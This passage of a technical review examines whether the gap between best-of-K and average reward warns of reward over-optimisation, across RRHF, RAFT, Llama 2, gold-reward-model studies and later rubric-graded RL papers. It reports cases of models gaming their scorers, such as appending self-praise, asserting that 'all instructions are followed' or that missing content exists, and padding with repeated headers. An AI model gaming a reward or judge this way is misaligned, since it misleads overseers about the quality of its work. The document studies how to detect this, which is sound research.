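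The gap between the best response's reward and the average candidate's reward left a lot of room for improvement, and training raised LLaMA's test reward from −1.89 to −1.34. But training on the dataset responses alone did slightly better, at −1.31, so adding LLaMA's own candidates didn't help in this run. The text also became stranger. Its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model (here GPT-2), rose from 20.78 to 67.12. When LLaMA wrote its candidates with ordinary beam search instead, the gap was even larger, at 1.00, but perplexity fell to 17.03 and the test reward reached −1.27.

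The small shortfall also depends on the training method. In the experiment without the ranking loss, the best-response reward was −1.00 and the test reward was −1.14, a shortfall of 0.14. The run with both parts of the loss used the same candidates and had a shortfall of 0.03. A larger shortfall can therefore simply mean that the model learned less from its data.

The paper's training curves, for Alpaca with all six candidates, show the loss falling as the average test reward rises. The loss levels off in the third and last pass through the data, when the reward reaches its maximum. Yuan and colleagues suggest that developers can track the loss to estimate the reward. The curves can't show how the gap between the best and average candidate rewards changed during training, because the candidates stayed the same throughout. They also can't rule out over-optimisation, because one reward model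 did all the scoring.

### Three rounds of training

Yuan and colleagues then used the trained Alpaca model to generate four new responses per prompt and ran a second round of training on these and the same two dataset responses. The resulting model generated the candidates for a third round.

| Round | Average candidate reward | Best-response reward | Test reward | Candidate gap | Training-best shortfall |
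|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

All the reward model's scores rose between the first round and the third, but the best-response reward rose by 0.30 and the test reward by only 0.08. The gap between them quadrupled, so the trained model no longer came close to the best of its candidates.

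The candidate gap also seems to widen slightly, but this comes from mixing dataset responses with the model's own. The dataset responses averaged −1.50 in every round, while the model's own improved. Without the dataset responses, the average reward for the model's own four was about −1.21, −0.95 and −0.83 in the three rounds. The best reward in the full set was higher than these averages by 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18. The best of the model's own four cannot exceed the best of all six, so the model's own gap was at most about 0.18 in the second and third rounds, compared with 0.19 in the first. The rewards for the policy's responses to the same prompt had therefore not moved further apart, and may have moved closer together.

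The reported standard deviations show a third trend, falling from 0.66 to 0.57 and then 0.56. Yuan and colleagues explain that better models produce more high-reward responses and so vary less. But these figures are probably not within-prompt spreads. For the sets with only the two dataset responses, the reported standard deviation is 0.79. The candidate gap of 0.22 implies that the two responses differ by 0.44 on average, which gives a within-prompt spread of only about 0.3. The rest must come mostly from differences between prompts, some of which get low rewards whatever the answer.

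### Praise after the answer

One reason for the growing shortfall may be that Yuan and colleagues scored the two sets of responses differently. A model trained on conversations can finish its answer and carry on, writing the user's next message and then its own reply. It can raise its score by writing a user message that asks whether the answer was perfect and then replying yes. The researchers therefore cut test responses at the end of the first reply, but they didn't cut the training candidates.

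If a training candidate contained such praise and the reward model rewarded it, the candidate would rank higher. The policy would learn to imitate it and write more praise in the next round, which would raise the best-response reward further. The test reward wouldn't rise, because the praise came after the cut. The table shows this pattern, but the explanation is an inference because the paper doesn't report how often the candidates contained self-praise.

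The reported figures allow a partial check because the model that wrote the candidates for one round is also the one whose test reward is listed for the previous round. Each model therefore has both a cut and an uncut score.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Test reward, cut | Average of its own candidates, uncut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 | −1.21 | −0.03 |
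| Alpaca after round 1 | −1.02 | −0.95 | 0.07 |
| Alpaca after round 2 | −0.96 | −0.83 | 0.13 |

The two scores are nearly equal before training, but the uncut score then exceeds the other by more each round, as it would if the model were learning to add praise. However, the candidates also answered training prompts, while the test responses answered new ones. After three passes through the training data, the model may do better on those prompts because of ordinary overfitting. Rescoring the same candidates with everything after the first reply removed would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

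Later models have found this kind of exploit. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models against rubrics for following instructions, reports that one model misled the automatic checker by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The remedy included extra rubric criteria, one of which required responses to be free of artefacts such as long self-evaluations. The change solved the problem in those experiments.

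In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such claims can raise a score. They trained a model to imitate a teacher that could see the rubric, then used reinforcement learning with a language model judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the responses. When the same judge regraded these with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote evidence, their average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. One response had received full marks for asserting that it was at least 7,000 words long and contained a full derivation, although the derivation was missing.

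A second model was first trained with a different kind of imitation, in which the teacher corrected the student's own responses token by token. Its average score was 0.894, and regrading lowered it only to 0.889. The two models scored similarly on the original proxy, but the second scored more than twice as high as the first after regrading. In the bad run, all eight candidates received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The within-checkpoint gap on those prompts was therefore zero, which a developer could easily have mistaken for success.

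### What people thought of the second model

If the growing shortfall in the RRHF experiments reflected over-optimisation, people should have liked the later models less. Yuan and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the first-round and second-round models on 100 pairs of responses. The second-round model won 10 comparisons, tied 90 and lost none. (An earlier version of the paper gives 8 wins and 92 ties.) If the models were equally good, the same model would win all ten untied comparisons only about once in 500 times.

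The second model was therefore probably a little better, even though the shortfall had nearly tripled from 0.07 to 0.19. A developer who stopped training because of that increase would have missed a small improvement.

This evidence has limits. Two workers gave the same verdict on only 57.7% of the pairs used to check agreement, although they rarely contradicted each other outright. The workers also probably read the responses after the cut, in which case the model could have been getting better at answering while also learning to praise itself in text they didn't see. They didn't judge the third-round model, which had the largest shortfall and gained only 0.02 in test reward.

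### When the policy writes its own candidates

In the runs described so far, the candidates were ready before each round of training began. Yuan and colleagues also tried online sampling, in which the policy generates new candidates as it trains. In the first version of their paper, they had warned that this would be very unstable if the model generated bad responses that got high rewards.

With online sampling, the average reward reached 0.34, compared with −1.02 for the first-round model and −1.24 for the responses people had preferred in the dataset. Perplexity rose to 63.78, from about 15 for the first-round model, and the replies became friendly but empty. This is the clearest case of over-optimisation in the paper. Cutting the test responses did not prevent it, because the exploit was now in the reply itself.

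Adding a penalty on KL divergence largely prevented this, with a reward of −0.86 and a perplexity of 19.76. The reward was still higher than the third-round model's −0.94, but the paper includes no human comparison for this run, so it is hard to say whether the responses were better.

Perplexity would have been a good warning sign here, but it failed in a smaller experiment in the same paper. The task was to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Online sampling without a KL penalty raised the reward from the starting model's 0.539 to 0.990. The policy did this by adding the same recommendation of the film to different reviews, including one that had just suggested the film came from a medical experiment gone wrong. Perplexity was 32.08, almost the same as the 32.09 in the run with a KL penalty, where the reward was only 0.635. A stock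 sentence is easy to predict, so repeating it doesn't raise perplexity.

The paper doesn't report the average candidate reward or the best-response reward for the online runs, so we can't tell how the gap between them changed during these collapses. It might have widened and then closed, as in the invented example of an exploit that scores 8. With those figures, the online runs could have tested the gap as a warning of over-optimisation.

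### Ranked training with a bad judge

Standard RRHF has no KL penalty, and *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) criticised it and similar ranking methods for having no constraint to stop the model from deteriorating. RRHF also trains the model to imitate the top response, which limits how far the model drifts to some extent, but this helps only if the top response is good.

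*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested a variant of RRHF on a task where the results could be checked. The training data were 2,302 school-level maths questions that a small model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Correctness couldn't separate the eight solutions, so a judge compared them in pairs, and each solution's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The variant works like RRHF but gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in reward.

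| Source of the ranking | Accuracy of one answer after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 67.8% |
| Stronger model | 70.3% |
| Random scores | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 55.4% |

The model's rankings were worse than chance. They had a correlation of −0.2 with the stronger model's rankings, so the training pushed the model towards solutions that the stronger model ranked lower. DPO with the same self-judgments raised accuracy slightly, to 69.3%. Hiss and colleagues think this is probably because DPO has a built-in KL constraint.

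The gap between the best and average rewards could not have provided a warning. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward of the eight solutions is always 0.5, whoever the judge is. If the judge is consistent, its favourite beats all the others and gets a reward of 1. The gap is therefore 0.5 for any consistent judge, whether its rankings improve the model or ruin it.

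## RAFT and Llama 2: best and typical reward across checkpoints

The RRHF paper gives best and average rewards for candidate sets that stayed fixed during each round of training. Two other projects from 2023, the RAFT fine-tuning method and Meta's Llama 2 models, come closer to showing how both rewards change with the policy.

### How RAFT works

RAFT repeats rejection sampling, with each updated model generating the candidates for the next round. Dong and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-7B, after fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each round used 2,048 prompts, with K responses to each. They continued until the reward levelled off, which took 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and 10 to 12 with K = 16 or 32.

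Dong and colleagues plot the model's own reward and the reward of its best-of-8 selection over a typical run with K = 8. Both rise during the run. They explain that the model learns from its best-of-8 selection, and that the improved model then produces a better selection to learn from. This explanation doesn't depend on the reward model being right. If the top-ranked responses contained an exploit, imitating them would raise both rewards in the same way.

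### How much of the difference did the model gain?

Dong and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick improbable words. The table compares the best-of-K reward before RAFT with the final model's average reward on held-out prompts. The average reward on those prompts was 0.772 before RAFT. The last column shows the increase in this average divided by the initial gap between 0.772 and the best-of-K reward.

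| Temperature | K | Initial best-of-K reward | Final test reward | Share of initial difference gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.198 | 54% |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.180 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.143 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.294 | 57% |

The run with the highest share has the lowest final reward. The final rewards are all within about 0.15 of each other, so the shares differ mainly because the initial best-of-K rewards differ. The shares therefore don't show that the model learned more at temperature 1.0.

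None of the runs reached the initial best-of-K reward, even after ten or more rounds. A model that imitated the best responses perfectly would have reached it in one round, and RRHF's models came close to the best of their candidates after one round. Ordinary overfitting may partly explain the shortfall, since Dong and colleagues found that the model trained at temperature 0.7 scored much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

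The sampling settings also differ. All test responses were sampled at temperature 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens, regardless of the training temperature. The initial best-of-K rewards come from responses sampled at the training temperatures, apparently on training prompts, so 0.772 is not the average reward of the candidate sets behind the third column.

The last two rows allow a rough estimate of the missing average reward, because they describe the same starting model at the same temperature. If the scores for each prompt are normally distributed, going from 8 to 32 candidates raises the best reward by about 0.65 standard deviations. The actual rise was 0.95, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 and an average reward of about 0.4. The gap between best and average reward would then be about 2.1 with 8 candidates and 3.0 with 32, with the whole increase of 0.95 coming from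 drawing more samples.

A larger K helped training, but less than one might expect from the initial gap. At temperature 0.85, the final test reward was 2.180 with K = 8, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32. This fits Dong and colleagues' bound, which grows slowly, as the square root of log K.

### Outside checks on RAFT

Dong and colleagues reported that RAFT raised perplexity from 3.78 to 4.03 in their main model, which was trained with K = 32 at temperature 1.0. The best PPO model had a perplexity of 4.16. These figures measure how well the trained model predicts the preferred responses in the dataset, so they are not comparable with those in the RRHF paper, which were computed on the model's own text.

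The share of distinct two-word sequences in the responses, a measure of diversity, rose slightly from 25.0% to 25.8%, but fell to 23.0% in the run at temperature 0.7.

Seven people then compared models on 100 test prompts without knowing which model had written which response. The K = 32 model won 40 comparisons against the K = 8 model, lost 24 and tied 36. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. GPT-4 also favoured the K = 32 model, by 48 to 37, and both people and GPT-4 preferred it to two PPO models. So the higher proxy reward probably meant better responses. But all the comparisons were between finished models, so they can't show whether quality had peaked earlier in the run.

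In an earlier RAFT run, the reward model mistakenly gave higher rewards to responses with emoji and the # symbol, and the policy soon began inserting both at random in its text. Dong and colleagues noticed because the diversity of the selected responses dropped quickly. They fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected responses before training.

A separate experiment used deliberately weaker reward models for training, one based on GPT-2 and one on the larger GPT-Neo-1.3B. The usual reward model stood in for true quality. Its scores first rose and then fell, while the reward from the weaker models kept rising or hovered around a fixed level. The fall was much larger with the GPT-2 reward model.

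True quality typically began to decline once the proxy reward had stopped rising or slowed, so Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the average reward rises slowly when rewards for responses to the same prompt vary little. If real training behaves similarly, the gap between best and average reward would tend to be narrow at the stage when quality declines, and a developer waiting for it to widen could miss the decline. This is only an inference, because the experiment tracked proxy reward and true quality but not the gap.

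### Maximum and median in Llama 2

The curves in *Llama 2* plot reward against the number of samples per prompt, from 1 to 100, rather than against training time. For each number of samples, Touvron and colleagues took the maximum and median reward for each prompt, then averaged each over the training prompts.

Reading the difference as potential gain assumes that the reward model can pick out the best response, and its accuracy depended heavily on how different the responses were. When annotators judged one response significantly better, the helpfulness reward model matched their preference 80.7% of the time. When they judged the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The top few of 100 samples may often be about equally good, so the later part of the rise in the maximum is weaker evidence of potential gain than the early part, where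 the choice is between responses that differ more.

Using the median instead of the mean also changes the difference. For the four scores 3.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6, the maximum exceeds the mean by 1.6 and the median by 1.95. These two differences can also change in very different ways during a run. One example is the invented exploit that scores 8 while ordinary responses score 1.5, if the candidate sets are large enough that the best response always contains the exploit.

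| Share of responses with the exploit | Maximum minus mean | Maximum minus median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 0 |

As the exploit spreads, the difference between the best and mean reward shrinks gradually, while the difference between the best and median reward stays the same until the exploit reaches half the responses, and then disappears.

### Temperature before and after reinforcement learning

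Touvron and colleagues also plotted the maximum reward at several temperatures for one model before reinforcement learning from human feedback and one after. The best temperature differed between the two. For the model after reinforcement learning, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 responses. They concluded that developers need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds.

This can be consistent with RAFT, where raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the best-of-8 reward by almost a full point. A higher temperature can lower the average reward while increasing the spread, and a larger candidate set benefits more from spread. Suppose that rewards are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 at a low temperature, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1 at a high temperature. The expected best-of-8 reward is then 2.14 at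 the low temperature and 2.07 at the high one. With 32 samples, the high temperature is ahead, at 2.78 against 2.66. The gap between best and average reward is 38% wider at the high temperature with either 8 or 32 samples.

A developer who follows Llama 2's advice and raises the temperature during a run can widen the gap between best and average reward without any change in the model or the scorer. Keeping the temperature fixed avoids this, but the gap may then narrow because reinforcement learning has made the model's sampling less random.

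### Did Llama 2's reward still track human preference?

Touvron and colleagues knew that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target, so they checked for this in several ways. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings agreed well with the reward models' scores overall. The researchers also found no divergence with a second, more general reward model trained on open-source preference data. They kept retraining the reward models on new comparisons of responses from the latest models, and suggest this may have helped.

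Llama 2's own reward models favoured it more than other judges did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller, though it still won more than 60% of the time. On a different set of about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties.

The team found at least one problem only by reading the responses. The third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems, even though the models had been improving continuously. The team then added top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely solved the problem.

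Retraining kept the reward models accurate, but it also made their scores harder to compare over time. A new reward model may give the same responses scores that are further apart or closer together. To compare gaps across versions, a developer would have to rescore the old responses with the new reward model.

### Newer training reports

Some reports from 2025 and 2026 still include curves of this kind, but mostly for tasks with checkable answers. These curves usually show pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a correct response scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, pass@k is the expected reward of the best of k responses, and pass@1 is the average reward.

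*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) plots best-of-32 accuracy on maths problems during training and gives the values at the start and end. *The Best of N Worlds* compares a coding model before and after GRPO with two kinds of reward. The table shows results from both papers, with the gap in percentage points.

| Training with GRPO | k | pass@1 | pass@k | Gap |
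|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 32 | 19.2% → 42.6% | 62.7% → 69.4% | 43.4 → 26.8 |
| Code, rewarded for the share of tests passed | 128 | 21.1% → 25.7% | 54.1% → 51.6% | 33.0 → 25.9 |
| Code, rewarded only for passing every test | 128 | 21.1% → 9.2% | 54.1% → 22.7% | 33.0 → 13.5 |

The gap between best and average reward narrowed in all three runs. In the maths run, the model improved on both measures. In the first coding run, it became more reliable but solved slightly fewer problems in 128 attempts. In the second, where the gap narrowed most, it became much worse on both measures. A developer could tell the runs apart from the two rewards, but not from the gap alone.

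These scores come from checking answers and running tests, so they are much closer to true quality than a reward model's score. The narrowing in the maths run thus shows what can happen when training goes well.

The practitioner guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives a rule for reading the two curves. If pass@1 rises and pass@64 falls, training has "sharpened" the model; if both rise, it has expanded what the model can do. Which of these happens may depend on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school maths problems when it started directly from a pre-training checkpoint. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model.

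The two rewards can also improve at different times. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), pass@64 rose by 5.08 points, 4.30 of them in the first 20 steps, while average accuracy was still rising at step 100. Even a checkable answer is an imperfect proxy, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On 50 hard problems, the share of responses with the right answer rose from 11.4% to 13.8% between steps 40 and 100, but the share that also had valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

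Curves for more open-ended tasks are rarer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) plots average and best-of-K performance for a coding model on held-out tasks, and both rise throughout training. Cursor takes this as evidence that the model was learning to solve new problems as well as becoming more reliable on old ones. Cursor also monitored the model's behaviour during training and noticed it leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using none of its tools except the terminal. It sometimes added rewards to correct such problems.

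In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to AI training code. They ran each proposal and used its measured performance as the reward. In one task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs, while the highest reward among 256 proposals fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

In the second task, the average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246. Failed proposals scored 0, and the unmodified code would have scored about 0.31. If every working proposal had scored 0.31, the rise would mean that the share of working proposals grew from 63% to 80%. The average can therefore move closer to the best score because fewer attempts fail, even if the successful ones are no better.

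Many reports publish only averages or benchmark scores, even when they use rejection sampling. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that a method that learns from all the samples did better than RAFT. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) then tested RAFT on maths and reported an average accuracy of 52.3%, or 56.1% with a modified version, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Its training curves show accuracy averaged over 16 responses. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) measures the benefit of rejection sampling by benchmark results, including a rise in the average maths score from 60.37 to 62.24.

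In *Autorubric* (2026), the mean rubric score on held-out prompts peaked at 0.795 and then fell to 0.629. The average alone was enough to show that training had gone on too long, but over-optimisation would not have appeared as a fall in the mean.

### Changes in the mix of prompts

Training software can also change the average and the gap by changing which prompts it counts. Some programs discard every candidate set whose responses all score the same, because GRPO can't learn from it. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) warns that the reward logged after this step can't show what the model learned. The logged reward, averaged over a run's 40 steps, was between 0.50 and 0.54 in every run.

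With pass/fail rewards, this filter also removes any sign of progress from the best-response reward, because every remaining set contains at least one pass and so has a best reward of 1. If the average reward of these sets stays near 0.5, the gap between best and average also stays near 0.5, even as more prompts drop out of the log because the model now solves them on every attempt.

Other programs give hard prompts more attempts. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) sampled about seven responses per step for the hardest prompts and four for the easiest. It cautions that its reward curves are not directly comparable with those of methods that sample evenly. Suppose a model solves one prompt 10% of the time and another 90% of the time. With four attempts at each, the average reward over all responses is 0.50 and the best-response reward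 is 0.67. With seven attempts at the hard prompt and still four at the easy one, the average falls to 0.39 and the best-response reward rises to 0.76. The gap for the same model more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.37.

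## Experiments that score the same responses independently

In one of the RAFT experiments, a stronger reward model that was not used in training scored the policy's responses. For a fair comparison, the second model has to score the same responses as the reward model used in training. Otherwise, a gap in scores caused by harder prompts in one set could be mistaken for over-optimisation.

With both scores, a researcher can find the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. To work as a warning, the best-response and average rewards would have to change recognisably around that point.

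### Replacing people with a gold reward model

People could provide the second score, but a full curve would take a very large number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

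In this set-up the gold score is correct by definition, so any disagreement between the two scores counts as the proxy's error. The experiment therefore leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their reward models may be too strongly correlated with one another for the results to apply to real training.

### Best-of-n selection past the turning point

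Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection they used the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is strictly an upper bound. It gives 1.8 for 16 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

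The coefficient α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Halving β with α fixed would double both the distance to the peak and its height. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

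Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average was zero. Best-of-n selection always samples from the starting model, so the average candidate reward stays at zero for every n. The best-of-n proxy curve therefore shows the gap between best and average reward within a checkpoint, plotted against n.

That curve kept rising as the gold score peaked and fell, because adding candidates never lowers the highest proxy score. A developer watching the two proxy rewards would have seen a constant average, a rising best score and a widening gap both before and after the gold score peaked. The developer also couldn't have compared the gap with a standard curve, because Gao and colleagues tried to find a formula for the proxy scores and didn't get a satisfactory fit.

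Comparing best-response rewards between reward models can be misleading. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to pick from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. After normalisation, the standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks higher proxy scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored those picks lowest.

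### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, with its own values of α and β:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The gold score under reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted coefficients. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, and it also over-optimised at a larger KL divergence. Best-of-n selection searches close to the starting model, so its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the policy from the previous step, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore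 be unsafe for the other.

The two methods look more alike when gold scores are plotted against proxy scores. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than the other method to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher.

Here the proxy curve is the average reward of the trained policy, and it kept rising after the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues did not report the reward of the best of several responses from each trained policy, so we don't know whether the gap between best and average reward was widening or narrowing when the gold score peaked.

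Two other results suggest that the proxy mattered more than the details of training. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that the penalty result may depend heavily on the training settings.

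They also used the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh data, as the Llama 2 team did. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, while α and β stay the same. The gains then add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Retraining adds the last term, βd log k. This is a calculation under simplifying assumptions, which Gao and colleagues left for later work to test.

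In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models. To make it more realistic, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards or by their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method showed over-optimisation in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

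The gap must have widened with n in all these cases, even where the gold score never fell. For PPO, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01) to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

A proxy can pass a best-of-n test, even one scored by a gold model, and still be unsafe to train on. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well at best-of-n selection when a gold model scored their picks. When the researchers trained policies on the same reward models with PPO, two of the three policies quickly got worse.

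### Measuring the proxy–true difference

Subtracting the true reward from the proxy reward makes sense only if both are on the same scale. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The difference can be arbitrarily large, but the proxy still ranks every response correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Wahi suggests subtracting the starting model's difference to isolate what optimisation has added, and always reporting the proxy and true rewards separately.

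*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) standardises the proxy and gold rewards before taking their difference. It estimates the expected value of each reward and of the difference under best-of-n selection from 256 scored samples per prompt, using the same weights for all three. During reinforcement learning, the gold model scores 10% of the training samples, or about 51 responses per step with 64 prompts and 8 responses to each. A check of this size would be enough for a developer to plot the best-response and average proxy rewards from the same batches alongside an estimate of true quality.

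Some scorers only compare responses, without giving each one a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with language model judges that pick the better of two stories. A larger judge, trained on Reddit readers' votes on stories, stood in for true quality. The researchers turned each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They fitted the ratings separately for each judge, so subtracting one judge's ratings from another's would be meaningless, but whether a judge's ratings rise or fall is still informative.

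A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before deciding reached a peak gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with a judge of the same size that answered directly peaked at 961, even though the reasoning judge had agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Training with the direct judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, so accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well a judge would work in training.

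The gap between best and average reward would not have helped detect over-optimisation, because it stays at 0.5 throughout the run if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The same happened with the judge that compared maths solutions in pairs.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduce the two best-of-n curves to one number. If f is the curve fitted to true quality and g the curve fitted to the proxy reward, then

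$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and k the largest value tested. They calculated γ for 14 reward models on maths problems, once with a strong reward model as the truth and once with the correctness of the answer. It was strongly correlated with how well policies performed after PPO training on each reward model ($r^2$ above 0.7). But measuring it took more than 500,000 responses per reward model. The number also doesn't locate the turning point, or even show that there is one. Two proxies can have the same γ when true quality collapses under one and merely rises more slowly than the proxy under the other.

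### A training run with two judges

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent example of a turning point during training. The researchers used GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt, to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. A language model graded each response against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 1,000 prompts from a different medical benchmark, and both the training judge and a stronger model from another company graded the same responses. They didn't train against the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much per token.

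Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

Yang and colleagues do not interpret the size of the difference, because one judge may be stricter. They rely instead on one curve falling while the other rises, which a constant difference in strictness can't explain. The stronger judge could still have become less reliable as the responses changed, but the disagreements at step 600 were very one-sided. For 41.5% of all criteria, the training judge found the criterion met and the stronger judge did not, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Late responses were also full of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which could satisfy criteria about structure without adding much content.

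The average proxy reward on the benchmark kept rising through the turning point, so it gave no sign of it. Yang and colleagues don't report the reward of the best of the 16 training responses, but the average training reward limits how much higher the best could have been. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it can't exceed 100%. If the average is 98%, the best response can't be more than 2 percentage points above it.

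The table compares the ordinary runs with runs that used the paper's remedy, rubric dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All figures are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the turning point.

| Training run | Average training reward | Largest possible gap | Stronger judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 98.0% | 2.0 points | 28.2% |
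| Medical, about half dropped | 97.6% | 2.4 points | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 94.8% | 5.2 points | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 95.7% | 4.3 points | 57.4% |

The average rewards are nearly the same with and without the remedy, and the gap must have been small in every run. A developer waiting for a wide gap would have missed the decline on medical questions and the steeper decline in science, where the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The figures don't rule out a brief widening earlier in training.

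Dropout barely changed the peak scores but made the later decline smaller. Yang and colleagues say it works because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward at every step. They ran almost every setting only once, so the 2-point improvement on medical questions is less certain than the 7-point improvement in science.

True quality can also fall almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and reported these early checkpoints:

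| Step | Average proxy reward in training | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Between steps 15 and 30, the average reward hardly moved, while accuracy fell by 6 points, a difference of only five questions. The decline continued, and by the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training. The responses also contained more citations and legal jargon. The proxy rewards in the table come from training batches, not from the held-out answers, so this is a weaker test than grading the same responses twice. The reported figures do not include the best-response reward.

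### Fixed pools of responses

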